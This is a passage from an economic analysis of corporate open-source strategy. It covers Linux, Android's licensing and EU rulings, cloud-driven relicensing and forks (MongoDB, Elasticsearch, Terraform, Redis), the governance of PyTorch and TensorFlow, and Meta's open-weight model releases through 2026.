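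Companies are less tempted to free-ride here than in the example because much of the work benefits whoever does it. Chip companies need drivers for their own chips. As with Apache, a company that shares a fix doesn't have to reapply it to each new version. The kernel's copyleft licence also offers some protection against free-riding.

Contributing also gives a company influence over Linux that it wouldn't get by only downloading it. Senior developers called maintainers decide which changes enter the parts of the kernel they look after. In version 6.19, Meta's employees wrote 2.6% of the changes but gave 11.8% of the approvals that maintainers add to other people's work, more than any other company's employees. Corbet regards these approvals as a measure of which companies have the most influence.

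Cooperation is easier when the partners want to escape the same supplier. Lerner and Tirole suggest that Oracle might want its database to run on Linux so that it would depend less on Solaris, an operating system owned by Sun. Gambardella and von Hippel, cited by Habibi, argue more generally that a supplier's customers may develop an open-source alternative together. The alternative is safer for them if no partner can take the supplier's place. Oracle's *chart topping contributions to linux kernel* presents it as a strength that "no one company is driving the development of the Linux kernel".

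### Spolsky's argument about commoditizing complements

The best-known statement of the complement strategy is *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay by the software entrepreneur Joel Spolsky on his blog, Joel on Software. Spolsky writes, "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements."

His examples go beyond free software. IBM published detailed specifications for its personal computer so that many companies would make memory cards and disk drives for it, and cheap add-ins helped sell the computer. Microsoft supplied the operating system but refused to give IBM an exclusive licence, so Microsoft could sell the same system to hundreds of companies making copies of IBM's machine. Competition drove down computer prices, and Microsoft earned the profit.

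If buyers will pay $1,000 for a server with an operating system, and competing manufacturers sell the server for $600, the only company selling the operating system can charge up to $400. Whoever faces the least competition can take most of what buyers are willing to pay above cost. Spolsky criticised Sun for this reason. Sun sold servers and paid for free software, but it also promoted Java, which let the same program run on any manufacturer's hardware. Together, these helped turn both software and hardware into commodities, which left Sun with nothing scarce to sell. Spolsky thought IBM's position was safer because it was becoming a consulting company, and free business software left customers with more money for consultants.

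Spolsky did not think a price of zero was enough to commoditize a product. Moving a hard drive from an IBM computer to a Dell is easy, but people used to Microsoft Office have to learn new habits and convert their files to use a free alternative. As long as switching takes effort, the established seller can continue to charge.

The essay offers little evidence of what companies expected to earn. Spolsky gives no figures for IBM's consulting business, and he admits that Netscape's managers may have found their strategy by accident. Nearly every technology company sells something that people use with software, so a complement is easy to find after the fact.

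### Android: open code and closed apps

Google bought a start-up called Android in 2005 and released its phone operating system, which uses the Linux kernel, as open source in 2008. Phone makers pay nothing for the code. Google earns most of its money from advertising, much of it beside search results, so it gains when cheaper phones bring more people online. Google had no operating system sales to lose. Under the release test, the main danger was that the code might help rivals. A manufacturer could take the code and make another company's search engine the default, leaving Google with the cost of development.

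Google limited that danger by keeping its most important apps closed. Anyone may use Android's code, but a manufacturer needs a licence from Google to offer the Play Store, from which most owners get their apps. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026) describes three kinds of agreement:

- **Distribution agreements.** To get the Play Store, a manufacturer had to pre-install Google Search and the Chrome browser.
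- **Anti-fragmentation agreements.** To get the Play Store and Google Search, a manufacturer had to promise not to sell any device running a version of Android that Google had not approved.
- **Revenue share agreements.** Google gave manufacturers and mobile networks a share of its advertising revenue if they did not pre-install a competing search service on an agreed range of devices.

The ban on unapproved versions restricted what the open-source licence allowed. Amazon built its Fire tablets on a fork of Android, but a phone maker that sold even one model with a fork risked losing the Play Store on all its other phones. The European Commission found that this kept developers of forks from reaching enough customers to grow, as Batchelor, Terra and Leshev (2026) explain in *Google Android, the Final Chapter*. Lerner and Tirole had foreseen a similar strategy, in which a company adds a valuable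 closed part to an open project and persuades others to write programs that depend on it, though Google had also paid for the open project itself.

In 2018 the Commission ruled that Google had abused its dominant position and fined it €4.34 billion. In 2022 the General Court, a lower EU court, overturned the findings on revenue sharing and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected Google's final appeal on 2 July 2026. It accepted that people tend to stay with the apps already on their phones, and that Google had not shown its apps were so widely used only because of their quality or users' preferences. It also upheld the ruling against the anti-fragmentation agreements.

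Google defended pre-installation partly as a way to fund free software. It said manufacturers agreed to pre-installation in return for apps they received free of charge, and that the Commission should have asked whether Android could have remained free without it. The Court of Justice held that the Commission could prove an abuse without answering that question. Google could still have raised the point to justify its conduct, but Batchelor and colleagues note that the General Court had found Google's evidence insufficient. The courts therefore never decided whether Google needed these restrictions to fund Android.

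Google's response to the Commission's decision offers some evidence. The decision stopped Google from earning its return through compulsory pre-installation, so in October 2018 it announced that manufacturers would have to pay for the Play Store and related closed apps on devices sold in Europe, while Android's code stayed free.

### Complements or rivals: evidence of motive

A company can also give software away to hurt a competitor. Suppose the company selling the $300 operating system uses the profit to build a search engine. A rival search company might fund the development of a free operating system just to cut off that income. The rival would gain even if demand for its own products stayed the same, whereas a server company gains only if it can sell more servers or charge more for them.

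Internal forecasts would be the best evidence of motive, because they would show whether a company was estimating extra sales of its own products or a rival's losses. Outsiders can look at whether the company keeps improving the free product after the rival has lost. It still has a reason to do so if the product is a complement to its own, but not if it only wanted to hurt the rival. Microsoft gave away Internet Explorer while Netscape was trying to sell its browser. After Netscape had lost most of its users, Microsoft took five years, from 2001 to 2006, to replace version 6 with version 7. This fits an attack on a rival better than a lasting interest in good free browsers, though Microsoft had other priorities in those years, including security.

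A company's choice of product and terms of release can also indicate its motive. A company that only wants to sell complements will usually welcome other suppliers of the free product, because they make it cheaper and more common. If a company has little to sell alongside the product it opens, and a rival earns a lot of money from that kind of product, the company is more likely trying to weaken the rival.

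The motives overlap when a rival could gain control of a complement, because a company that wants to keep the complement cheap then has to stop the rival from dominating it. Spolsky used this idea to explain why Netscape opened its code even though Microsoft's browser was already free. If Microsoft became the only supplier, it could later make browsing more expensive, for example by raising the price of Windows.

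Android fits this mixed case. Google kept paying for it after Microsoft abandoned its phone system, as a company with a complement to sell would. Google wanted phones to be cheap, but it also wanted their owners to find its search engine first. If it had wanted only cheap phones, it could have welcomed forks, whose users could also search with Google. It discouraged them, and the Commission concluded that the restrictions were meant to protect Google's dominance in search and the resulting advertising revenue.

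## MongoDB, Elasticsearch and Terraform: when cloud companies earned the revenue

Google could give Android away because phone makers still needed Google's closed apps. MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis had less closed software to withhold. Each led the development of an open-source program that businesses run on their servers, and programmers tried it for free and came to depend on it. Each company hoped to sell support, extra features or hosting (running the program for the customer) to businesses that would rather pay than manage the program themselves.

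Anyone could sell hosting for an open-source program, not only the company that developed it. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), began offering Elastic's search engine, Elasticsearch, as a service in 2015. Redis (2018) complained that cloud companies were earning hundreds of millions of dollars from open-source programs they had not developed.

### Why a host can undercut the author

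Suppose a start-up spends $10 million a year developing a database and has 10,000 hosting customers. Running the database for one customer costs $2,000 a year, so the start-up must charge $3,000 to break even. A cloud company downloads the same program and runs it for $2,000 per customer. It pays nothing for development, so it can charge $2,500 and still earn $500 on each customer. If the start-up matches that price, it loses $5 million a year. If it keeps its price and half its customers leave, it must spread the $10 million over the remaining 5,000, and its break-even price rises to $4,000.

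The cloud company wins here without being more efficient. In practice it also owns the data centres, while the start-up may be renting computers, and customers can add the database to a bill they already pay. In ITPro's *Redis insists license changes were the "only way to compete with Amazon and Google"*, Redis said that a major US company had used its software for years before discovering that it had been paying Google for it. VA Linux lost its server business to larger manufacturers in much the same way, but it had not paid for most of the work on Linux.

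### MongoDB: a licence aimed at hosts

Ordinary copyleft does not help a program's author when a cloud company hosts the program. The GPL's main condition applies to those who distribute a program, and a host does not distribute it, because customers only connect to a copy on the host's machines. The Affero GPL (AGPL) partly closes this gap by requiring anyone who modifies the program and lets others use it over a network to offer them the modified source. But a cloud company can publish its changes, or make none, and keep hosting the program without paying the author.

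On 16 October 2018, MongoDB (2018) moved new versions of its database from the AGPL to its own licence, the Server Side Public License (SSPL). The SSPL requires any company that offers the program as a service to publish the source code of the whole service, including its software for management, monitoring and backup. Few cloud companies would want to publish this code, so most would have to buy a commercial licence or stay on the last AGPL version. MongoDB said it had invested about $300 million in research and development over a decade, while cloud vendors could "capture all of the value while contributing little back to the community". It asked the Open Source Initiative to approve the SSPL, but MongoDB's *Server Side Public License FAQ* acknowledges that the licence is not approved.

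Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, looked for forks that followed relicensing, the release of later versions under stricter terms, and found no lasting fork of MongoDB. AWS instead sold DocumentDB, a database compatible with MongoDB, according to 21CTO's *Why Did MongoDB Switch Licenses and How Is AWS Responding with DocumentDB?* A rival can therefore get around a licence by imitating how a program behaves, although that takes more work than copying its code.

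### Elastic and OpenSearch

In January 2021 Elastic announced that new versions of Elasticsearch would move from the permissive Apache 2.0 licence to a choice between the SSPL and its own Elastic License, which also restricts hosting. In Elastic's *Doubling down on open, Part II*, its founder, Shay Banon, argued that cloud companies were diverting money that would otherwise have gone back into the product. In Elastic's *Amazon*, he also complained that AWS had called its service Amazon Elasticsearch Service and that customers took it for a joint product. Elastic had already sued over the trademark. The licence change made little difference to most users, since over 90% of new downloads were already of a version under the Elastic License.

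AWS announced a fork the following week. The new terms did not apply to versions already released, so AWS could start from version 7.10, the last under Apache 2.0. It launched the fork as OpenSearch in April 2021 and paid for most of the work. Foster found that seven Amazon employees wrote 80% of the lines added in the first year. Elastic had forced its largest free-rider to pay for development, but the money went to Amazon's engineers. AWS gave OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation in September 2024.

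### HashiCorp and OpenTofu

Terraform lets engineers describe the servers and networks they need in a text file and sets them up automatically. On 10 August 2023 HashiCorp, Terraform's developer, announced that it would move future releases from the Mozilla Public License, a mild copyleft licence, to the Business Source License. Companies may still use the code in their business, but not to provide a product that competes with HashiCorp's. Each release returns to the Mozilla licence after four years, according to BMann Consulting's *Business Source License*.

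HashiCorp described the large cloud companies as close partners. It complained about other vendors that sold services built on its products without contributing much. Its co-founder Armon Dadgar said in Runtime's *HashiCorp closes a door* that asking these vendors politely was unlikely to change their behaviour, given their incentives.

Those vendors funded the fork. More than 100 companies backed a manifesto asking HashiCorp to reconsider, and when it did not, the organisers started what became OpenTofu under the Linux Foundation, with at least 18 full-time developers committed for five years. env0, a vendor with an interest in a low figure, said HashiCorp had kept the equivalent of only about five full-time engineers on Terraform. Foster counted 21 HashiCorp employees who made at least five changes in the year before relicensing, though some may have worked on Terraform only part of the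 time.

None of OpenTofu's contributors had worked on Terraform before. Employees of Spacelift, env0 and Scalr wrote about 80% of the lines added in the first year. OpenTofu's regular contributors made 540 changes, a third of the 1,620 that HashiCorp's regular contributors made to Terraform over nearly the same period. IBM completed its purchase of HashiCorp in February 2025 and still develops Terraform. In October 2026 it announced features for managing the work of AI agents (Chen, 2026, *Terraform advances infrastructure lifecycle management for the agentic era*).

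### Redis and Valkey

Redis, which keeps data in memory so that other programs can fetch it quickly, had the permissive BSD licence. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo released it in 2009, and the company now called Redis, founded in 2011, later took over its development. On 20 March 2024 Redis (2024) announced that new versions would be available under either the SSPL or its own licence, which bars others from selling the program as a service. It said most commercial sales of Redis went through the largest cloud companies. Those companies would now have to agree terms with Redis to offer new versions. Microsoft said it would continue its collaboration.

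Eight days later other contributors started a fork, Valkey, at the Linux Foundation. AWS, Google Cloud, Oracle, Ericsson and Snap supported it from the start. AWS acknowledged "a large business interest" in Valkey's success, since it sold services built on the older, open versions of Redis. Unlike OpenTofu's developers, many of Valkey's already knew the code. Of the 29 people who contributed regularly in the first six months, 18 had worked on Redis.

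### Why Elastic and Redis added the AGPL

Elastic added the AGPL as a license option in August 2024, which made Elasticsearch open source again. Redis did the same with version 8 in May 2025. Both companies said their earlier license changes had achieved their purpose. Elastic argued that Amazon was now fully invested in its own fork and that customers were less confused about who supplied what. *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license* (Trollope, 2025) said that AWS and Google now maintained their own fork, but acknowledged that the earlier license change had hurt the company's relationship with its community.

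Redis had rejected the AGPL for some of its add-ons in 2018 because the licence did not stop cloud companies from hosting them. This mattered less by 2025, when the largest hosts had engineers and customers committed to Valkey. The AGPL also puts permissively licensed forks at a disadvantage, because Redis can use Valkey's BSD-licensed code but Valkey cannot use new Redis code without accepting the AGPL's conditions.

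Both companies had reason to restore their reputations. In research the Linux Foundation published in November 2026, commercial open-source companies ranked brand and trust, rather than code, as their top competitive advantage.

### Revenue and contributions after relicensing

Relicensing probably didn't raise revenue much. RedMonk's *software licensing changes and their impact on financial outcomes* (2024) looked at MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent, another company that had relicensed part of its software. Their revenue grew at about the same rate after the change as before. MongoDB's market value rose enormously, Elastic's rose moderately and HashiCorp's fell. None of the four was profitable.

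This evidence is thin because it covers only four companies, three of which were RedMonk's clients. Confluent published no accounts from before it relicensed, and HashiCorp had relicensed only a year before the analysis. Steady growth also does not show that relicensing failed, because growth might have slowed if cloud companies had kept hosting each new version without paying for it.

Foster's figures on contributions are more informative. The table counts regular contributors, those who made at least ten changes to Elasticsearch or OpenSearch, or at least five to the other programs. It covers the year before and the year after the license change, except that the later figures for Redis and Valkey cover six months.

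| Original program | Outsiders' share of changes before | Outsiders' share after | Regular contributors to the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | 1% (3 people) | 1% (2 people) | OpenSearch: 9, of whom 7 at Amazon |
| Terraform | 1% (2 people) | 1% (2 people) | OpenTofu: 31 at 11 organisations |
| Redis | 54% (12 people) | 0% (nobody) | Valkey: 29 at 10 organisations |

Elastic and HashiCorp had few outside contributors to lose. Redis lost all its regular outside contributors, but its own employees had added 80% of the new lines before relicensing, though a few very large changes inflated that share.

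Evidence on adoption is weaker still. The Stack's *Redis reverts to open-source* reported in May 2025 that Valkey had 20,700 stars on GitHub, but a star is a bookmark and doesn't show that anyone runs the program. Stricter licences also don't have a uniform effect on activity. *The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects* (Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) found that a move from restrictive to permissive terms was associated with less activity in C projects and more in Python projects.

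### Free-riding or a broken promise

The companies say they are defending their work against free-riders, and for Elasticsearch the figures largely support them. Elastic's employees wrote 96% of the lines added in the year before the change. AWS replied in *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch* that it had submitted its improvements to Elastic, and listed nine. It also counted more than 230 contributions in 2020 to Lucene, the free search library on which Elasticsearch depends. The Lucene contributions are awkward for Elastic, which had also built its business on software that others helped write.

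AWS also accused Elastic of breaking a promise. In 2018 Elastic had said that it had not changed the licence on its Apache-licensed code "and we never will". Redis promised the same year that its core program would always remain under the BSD licence, and Redis (2021) repeated the promise. People chose these programs, built products on them and sent in patches partly because the terms were open. By the time the terms changed, leaving was expensive. The programmer Drew DeVault, quoted by InfoQ (2021), objected that Elasticsearch "belongs to its 1,573 contributors". But he accepted that the contributors had allowed Elastic to distribute their work without restriction, so his objection was more moral than legal.

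Both accounts can be true of the same company. A start-up needs goodwill most before anyone uses its program, but its need for revenue is greatest later, after investors have waited years for a return. Users can't rely much on an early promise if the company can withdraw it later. The charge of bad faith is strongest against Redis, which made its promise twice and had outside contributors who did much of the work. Its complaint that cloud companies gave little back is weak, because Amazon, Alibaba and Tencent employed some of those contributors.

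A company can make a promise to keep its software open more credible by giving up the power to break it. Dmitrenko (2026), in *Why Memory Components Fail*, examined 105 data and AI tools and recorded which became less open between 2018 and May 2026, through new licences, withdrawn features or similar changes. Of 50 projects controlled by a single venture-backed company, 23 became less open, compared with only one of 40 foundation-governed projects without venture funding. The sample was not random, and projects under financial pressure may simply be less likely to join a foundation.

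One dispute shows how a foundation can prevent relicensing. In 2025 Synadia tried to take back NATS, a messaging program it had given to a foundation, and put it under the Business Source License. The foundation's parent, the Linux Foundation, controlled the name, and Synadia settled, leaving the program under Apache 2.0. But a foundation cannot make a company keep doing free work. In 2024 Buoyant left the source code of its networking program Linkerd open but began supplying stable, ready-to-run releases only through a commercial product.

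### How a fork limits the author

A company can fund an open-source program by selling hosting only while enough customers will pay it more than it costs to run the program. If competitors offer an equivalent service for less, the company must find other income, cut development or change the licence.

Changing the licence lets the start-up charge hosts, but only up to what a fork would cost them. Suppose the cloud company in the earlier example has 5,000 customers when the start-up bans free hosting. If maintaining a fork would cost $3 million a year, or $600 per customer, the cloud company will not pay more than that for a licence to an equivalent program. If three cloud companies of that size share the fork, it costs each only $200 per customer. The start-up can then collect at most $3 million from all three towards its $10 million of development. To charge more, it has to make its version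 better than the fork.

The possibility of a fork also protects ordinary users. All four companies let businesses keep using the programs internally for free and restricted mainly competitors. If they had tried to charge everyone, many more companies would have had a reason to fund a fork. But somebody still has to pay for a fork, and the main backers of OpenSearch, OpenTofu and Valkey were companies that already made money from the original program. Some users now plan for license changes. A company interviewed for *Internal Vulnerabilities, External Threats* (2025) activated a contingency plan as soon as a data retrieval program it used moved to the SSPL.

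Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 uses a similar remedy against hosts. But a fork is a weaker threat to the developer of a large model, because rivals who want to keep improving the forked model must pay for expensive training as well as engineers.

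## TensorFlow and PyTorch: free tools from AI companies

Unlike MongoDB and Elastic, which depended on revenue from the programs they gave away, Google and Meta earned most of their money from advertising. They built TensorFlow and PyTorch because their own engineers needed them. The release test doesn't count the cost of building a tool for internal use, and neither company had been selling its tool. But both kept paying for most of the work after the release, so they must have expected something in return.

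### What the two programs do

TensorFlow and PyTorch are frameworks for building and training neural networks, the layered calculations that use a model's weights. Engineers describe a network's layout in a short program, and the framework derives the formulas for adjusting the weights and spreads the arithmetic over many chips. Without a framework, engineers would have to derive those formulas themselves each time they changed the layout. Engineers also use frameworks for inference.

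Google released TensorFlow in November 2015. Meta, then called Facebook, released PyTorch under a permissive licence in 2017. PyTorch became the more popular of the two, partly because people found it easier to use. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) cites a count in which almost 70% of machine-learning papers that came with code used PyTorch.

### What Google and Meta stood to gain

When Google released TensorFlow, few people knew how to train a neural network. *Engineering value* (Rock, 2022) suggests several reasons why Google wanted to change that. If students and engineers elsewhere learned TensorFlow, Google could recruit people who already knew its tools. The public had learned MapReduce, an earlier Google technology, through open-source versions, and Google would have had to retrain recruits who knew only those. Outsiders might also improve TensorFlow, and people who learned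 to train models would need computers, which Google rents out through its cloud business.

Meta had no cloud business to promote. Yue and Nagle suggest that it gained expertise it could use in its own products, benefited early from software that others built on PyTorch, and earned a reputation that may have let it hire good engineers for less, though they acknowledge that evidence for this is scarce. Meta's leaders also said that they invested in PyTorch to have control over the technology's future. *The Private Value of Open Source Innovation* lists such control as a benefit of wide adoption, along with a surrounding set of products that makes customers reluctant to switch.

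### What TensorFlow's release was worth to other companies

A free tool that makes a scarce skill common should help companies that employ people with that skill. Suppose a company has spent heavily on data systems that are useful only to machine-learning specialists, and employs 100 of them at $300,000 a year. If many more people learn the skill and salaries fall to $250,000, the company saves $5 million a year without becoming more productive. Investors who expect this will pay more for its shares even before salaries fall.

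Rock looked for this effect in the market values of public companies from 2014 to 2017. Rock used LinkedIn profiles to count the AI skills each company's employees listed in each quarter, then compared how market values changed after TensorFlow's release at companies with more and fewer of these skills. The comparison adjusted for assets, the workforce's education and other technical skills. It left out Google, which had chosen when to release the program.

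After the release, each additional 1% of AI skills was associated with $7 million to $11 million more in market value, depending on the adjustments. Companies with more AI skills did not become more productive over the same years. Rock therefore attributes the gain to investors expecting talent to become easier to hire, which made existing investments in AI worth more.

A few companies account for much of the effect. Without the fifth of companies that had the most AI skills, the estimate fell to about $3 million for each 1%, and the statistical evidence for any effect became weak. Rock also compared companies that had AI skills with a weighted mix of similar companies that had none. The estimated average gain was $1.6 billion for the 605 companies with any AI skills, and $14.3 billion for the 60 whose employees listed deep learning, the branch of AI that TensorFlow was made for. Anything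 else that favoured large technology companies in 2016 and 2017 could have produced a similar pattern among so few firms. However, Rock found no comparable jump for related skills such as data science and cloud computing, which rules out some of these explanations. Interest in deep learning rose quickly from late 2015, but Rock accepts that another event at about the same time could have caused the rise.

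The study also does not show how much Google itself gained, because it excludes Google and estimates only the benefit to others. By Rock's reasoning, Google should have gained more than most, because it had already invested so much in AI.

### PyTorch's move out of Meta's control

Anyone could use and change PyTorch, but Meta decided which changes went into the official version. Such control can create what economists call a hold-up problem, in which a company avoids an investment because someone else could later destroy its value.

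Suppose a chip company would spend $10 million to make PyTorch run well on its chips, and expects $15 million in profit from the extra sales, before subtracting that cost. If there is a 40% chance that Meta will drop support for those chips before the sales come in, the expected profit is $9 million, which is less than the cost, so the company won't invest. If the chance falls to 10%, the expected profit is $13.5 million and the investment is worth making. The company could maintain the support in a fork, but that would help little if its customers stayed with the official version.

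A company that only uses PyTorch in its own products faces less risk. It relies on the basic commands everybody uses, which Meta is unlikely to change much, and the licence lets it keep using the code even if Meta does.

In September 2022 Meta announced that it was handing PyTorch to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation. Meta now shared the governing board with AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and other companies joined later. The licence stayed the same, so the move changed control of PyTorch but not who could use it. Yue and Nagle used the move to test the hold-up explanation. They collected the code changes that 4,138 people made between April 2020 and September 2023, and identified their employers from email addresses and online profiles. They treated April to September 2022 as a transition period because some companies already knew of the plan.

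The table gives the percentage of each group's contributors who were active in an average month, calculated from Yue and Nagle's regression results. A contributor is anyone who made a change at any point in the period.

| Contributors | Before April 2022 | April to September 2022 | From October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip companies | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| Other outside companies | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| People with no known company | 4 | 4 | 4 |
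| Meta | 12 | 16 | 12 |

Chip companies' activity doubled, based on the coefficients in Yue and Nagle's table, although they report the increase as 47%. Cloud companies and application developers, which mainly use PyTorch, did not contribute more. The hold-up explanation predicts this pattern. Google counts as a chip company here because almost all its contributions helped PyTorch run on Google's own AI chips.

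ChatGPT came out two months after the announcement, and the excitement about AI might have drawn in chip companies anyway. Yue and Nagle therefore made the same comparison for TensorFlow, which Google still controlled. Contributions to TensorFlow from chip companies and from other outside companies fell at similar rates. In PyTorch, chip companies tended to do less in the parts where Meta was also doing less, so they were not simply replacing Meta's engineers.

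Unlike other chip companies' contributions, Nvidia's fell. It had worked on PyTorch for years, and until March 2021 its graphics chips were the only ones PyTorch fully supported. Yue and Nagle suggest that Nvidia had little reason to fear losing support, because so many PyTorch users owned its chips. Shared control may also have reduced the influence it could gain by contributing.

Meta's activity rose during the transition and then dropped back. Yue and Nagle conclude that the move produced little or no net increase in work on PyTorch, because a sponsor has less reason to invest once it gives up control. They can't establish that the move caused the drop in Meta's activity, since Meta chose the timing as part of a wider strategy. Meta also announced 11,000 job cuts that November.

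The result for chip companies is more convincing, but it comes from a single event that affected everyone who worked on PyTorch. In PyTorch's main collection of code, the only part whose technical control passed to the Linux Foundation, chip companies' relative gain was about a third smaller and only marginally significant. Nagle's research laboratory receives funding from the Linux Foundation, although the finding about total work does little to promote the foundation.

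Meta also kept more control than the announcement suggested. As of July 2024, only its employees could merge changes into the official code, because Meta ran its own services directly from that code. The board dealt with business decisions and left the existing technical leaders in place. However, chip companies brought their concerns about support to the board, and they seem to have invested more once they could appeal to it, even though Meta's engineers still merged the changes.

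### Rebuilding a product on a rival's code

Some companies go beyond contributing and build their own product on a competitor's open-source code. In December 2018, Microsoft announced it would abandon its own browser technology and rebuild Edge on Chromium, the Google-led project behind Chrome. *Open at the Core* (Haese and Peukert, 2025) studied what happened to both products, using other browsers and browser projects for comparison.

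Work on Chromium increased, mainly because Microsoft's engineers joined. Contributions from developers outside Google and Microsoft rose by 6%, partly because people who had worked on Microsoft's other open-source projects began contributing to Chromium too. The number of people who reported security flaws in Edge rose by 271%, and fixing a flaw in the shared core protects the users of every browser built on it. But when Haese and Peukert compared Chromium with competing projects, they found only a brief surge in contributions, which came when Microsoft was preparing the first version of the new Edge.

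Microsoft got a browser that could do about as much as Chrome. It cut the time between releases from 203 days to 53, and Edge's market share rose by 4 percentage points. But its engineers abandoned most of the features they had developed, and pages loaded more slowly on average. Edge took users from smaller Chromium browsers and Microsoft's Internet Explorer, but not from Chrome. In terms of the release test, Google received a competitor's engineering work and lost few users by helping it.

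Google also kept its leading role in Chromium. Microsoft can propose changes and could fork the code if Google rejected them, but it might then have to maintain a browser core alone again. Haese and Peukert warn that a shared core can become a chokepoint, because a change in the main sponsor's incentives affects everyone who builds on that core. OpenAI joined that group in October 2025, when it released a browser based on Chromium.

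The two economists also examined 13,740 open-source AI projects on GitHub. After a company began contributing to a project, contributions from both outsiders and the project's owner rose and stayed higher over the following year. Companies may choose projects that are already growing, so their arrival may not have caused all of the increase. Still, the finding is evidence against the fear that paid engineers drive other contributors away.

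### Why outside code is useful to the sponsor

A sponsor can use outsiders' work because code comes in separate pieces that people can read and test. A chip company that speeds up one operation in PyTorch submits the few files it has changed. The maintainers review and test the changes, then merge them into the official version, and Meta's own services then run on the improved code. Even support for chips that Meta doesn't own may help it, since a wider choice of chips would strengthen its bargaining position with Nvidia.

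Outsiders have done only a modest share of the work, though. Up to 2024, Meta made 71% of the changes to PyTorch, other companies 18% and everyone else 11%. Meta therefore received about four changes from others for every ten it made, whereas Intel received about eighty for every ten it made in version 7.0 of the Linux kernel. This comparison doesn't account for the size or usefulness of each change, but it suggests that Meta paid for most of PyTorch's development.

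The sponsors of PyTorch and Chromium can merge outsiders' code, so neither project is evidence of what a sponsor gains when it can't. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model may change millions of numbers at once, and the developer can't check each change and add it to its next model as it would a patch. Habibi found that researchers who study language models became more active after Meta released its LLaMA model, but his theory of why companies release models assumes that outside work improves the owner's version. Rock's explanation of TensorFlow depends less on merging, because people who learn a free tool become easier to hire even if they never contribute code.

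## Meta: from Llama to Muse Spark Open

Meta paid for most of the work on PyTorch because it needed the tool for its own use. It also needs language models for its assistant and apps, and from 2023 it published the weights of most of the models it trained. Publishing them did not reduce its sales, because it did not charge businesses for access to its models. In 2026 Meta kept a new model closed, began selling access to it, and then published the weights of a later version.

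### Meta's models since 2023

| Model | Date | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | Weights for researchers, no commercial use |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Open weights, commercial use with restrictions |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Open weights, commercial use with restrictions |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Open weights, commercial use with restrictions |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Never released | None |
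| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Open weights, separate agreement for large hosts |
| Muse Wonder | Autumn 2026 | Closed |

Llama-based models were downloaded from Hugging Face over 30 million times, according to a Meta count cited by Habibi. But Meta took longer to release each new large model. According to RedMonk, it released the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model and those of Llama 3.1 96 days after the announcement, and it never released Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model.

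Llama 4 damaged Meta's reputation. *Life After Llama* recounts critics' allegations that Llama 4's training data contained answers to the tests used to rank models. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Meta made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer and offered some recruits pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

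Wang's new laboratory launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Only selected partners could build on it, which Fortune (2026) called more restrictive than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. In July it put Muse Spark 1.1 on general sale, charging $1.25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) that a customer sent and $4.25 per million that the model produced. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta had never charged businesses for a model before, and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the price was about a quarter of what Anthropic and OpenAI charged for comparable models.

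On 10 August Meta announced Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that can run on a personal computer, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. It released them on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Two high-end Apple desktop computers can hold all of it. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives no training cost.

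Meta did not open its newest work. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that the company had already released Muse Spark 1.3 to developers and that it kept the more advanced Muse Wonder closed.

### Whom the licences restrict

Meta describes the licence for Muse Spark Open as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that developers pay nothing to adapt the model or put it in their own software. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. The licence also requires products to carry the label "Built with Muse Spark Open" and forbids military and critical-infrastructure uses.

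The Llama licences instead restricted the largest companies. Under the Llama 3.2 terms, a company had to request a licence from Meta if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. Only a handful of companies are that large, and several of them compete with Meta for people's attention. A host with fewer users could sell access to Llama without asking. Meta began to restrict hosts only after it had started selling access itself. MongoDB and Redis had also restricted hosts when cloud companies took their customers.

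On 16 October, the day after the release, ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed five outside hosts, all charging $1.25 and $4.25, the same prices Meta had charged for version 1.1 in July. Because these hosts pay nothing for training, they should have been able to charge less. Their agreements with Meta may have prevented this, Meta's price may already have been close to the cost of running the model, or the hosts may simply have copied Meta's price on the first day. If the price is close to cost, Meta earns little from selling access and loses little when customers go elsewhere.

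### Zuckerberg's reasons in 2024

Zuckerberg made his fullest early case for open models in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which compared Llama to Linux. In a passage quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, he wrote that Meta must "always have access to the best technology" and must not be locked into a competitor's. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing* reports that he attributed this concern to Apple's control over what Meta could build on its devices. He also argued that releasing models "doesn't undercut" Meta's revenue, because selling AI was not its business.

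Meta had no sales to lose, and it would have trained the models for its own services anyway. Under the release test, even a small benefit could therefore justify publishing the weights, as long as doing so did not help rivals too much.

Fear of depending on a competitor explains why Meta trains models, but not why it gives them away. A closed Muse Spark protects Meta from depending on Apple or Google just as well as an open one. Release adds to that protection only if others build things Meta can use. Chip companies and inference software makers have a reason to support a model that many people run, and some of their improvements may also lower the cost of running Meta's own services. Muse Spark Open came with optimizations for chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia. Unlike Linux, though, Llama had only one company paying to develop the models themselves.

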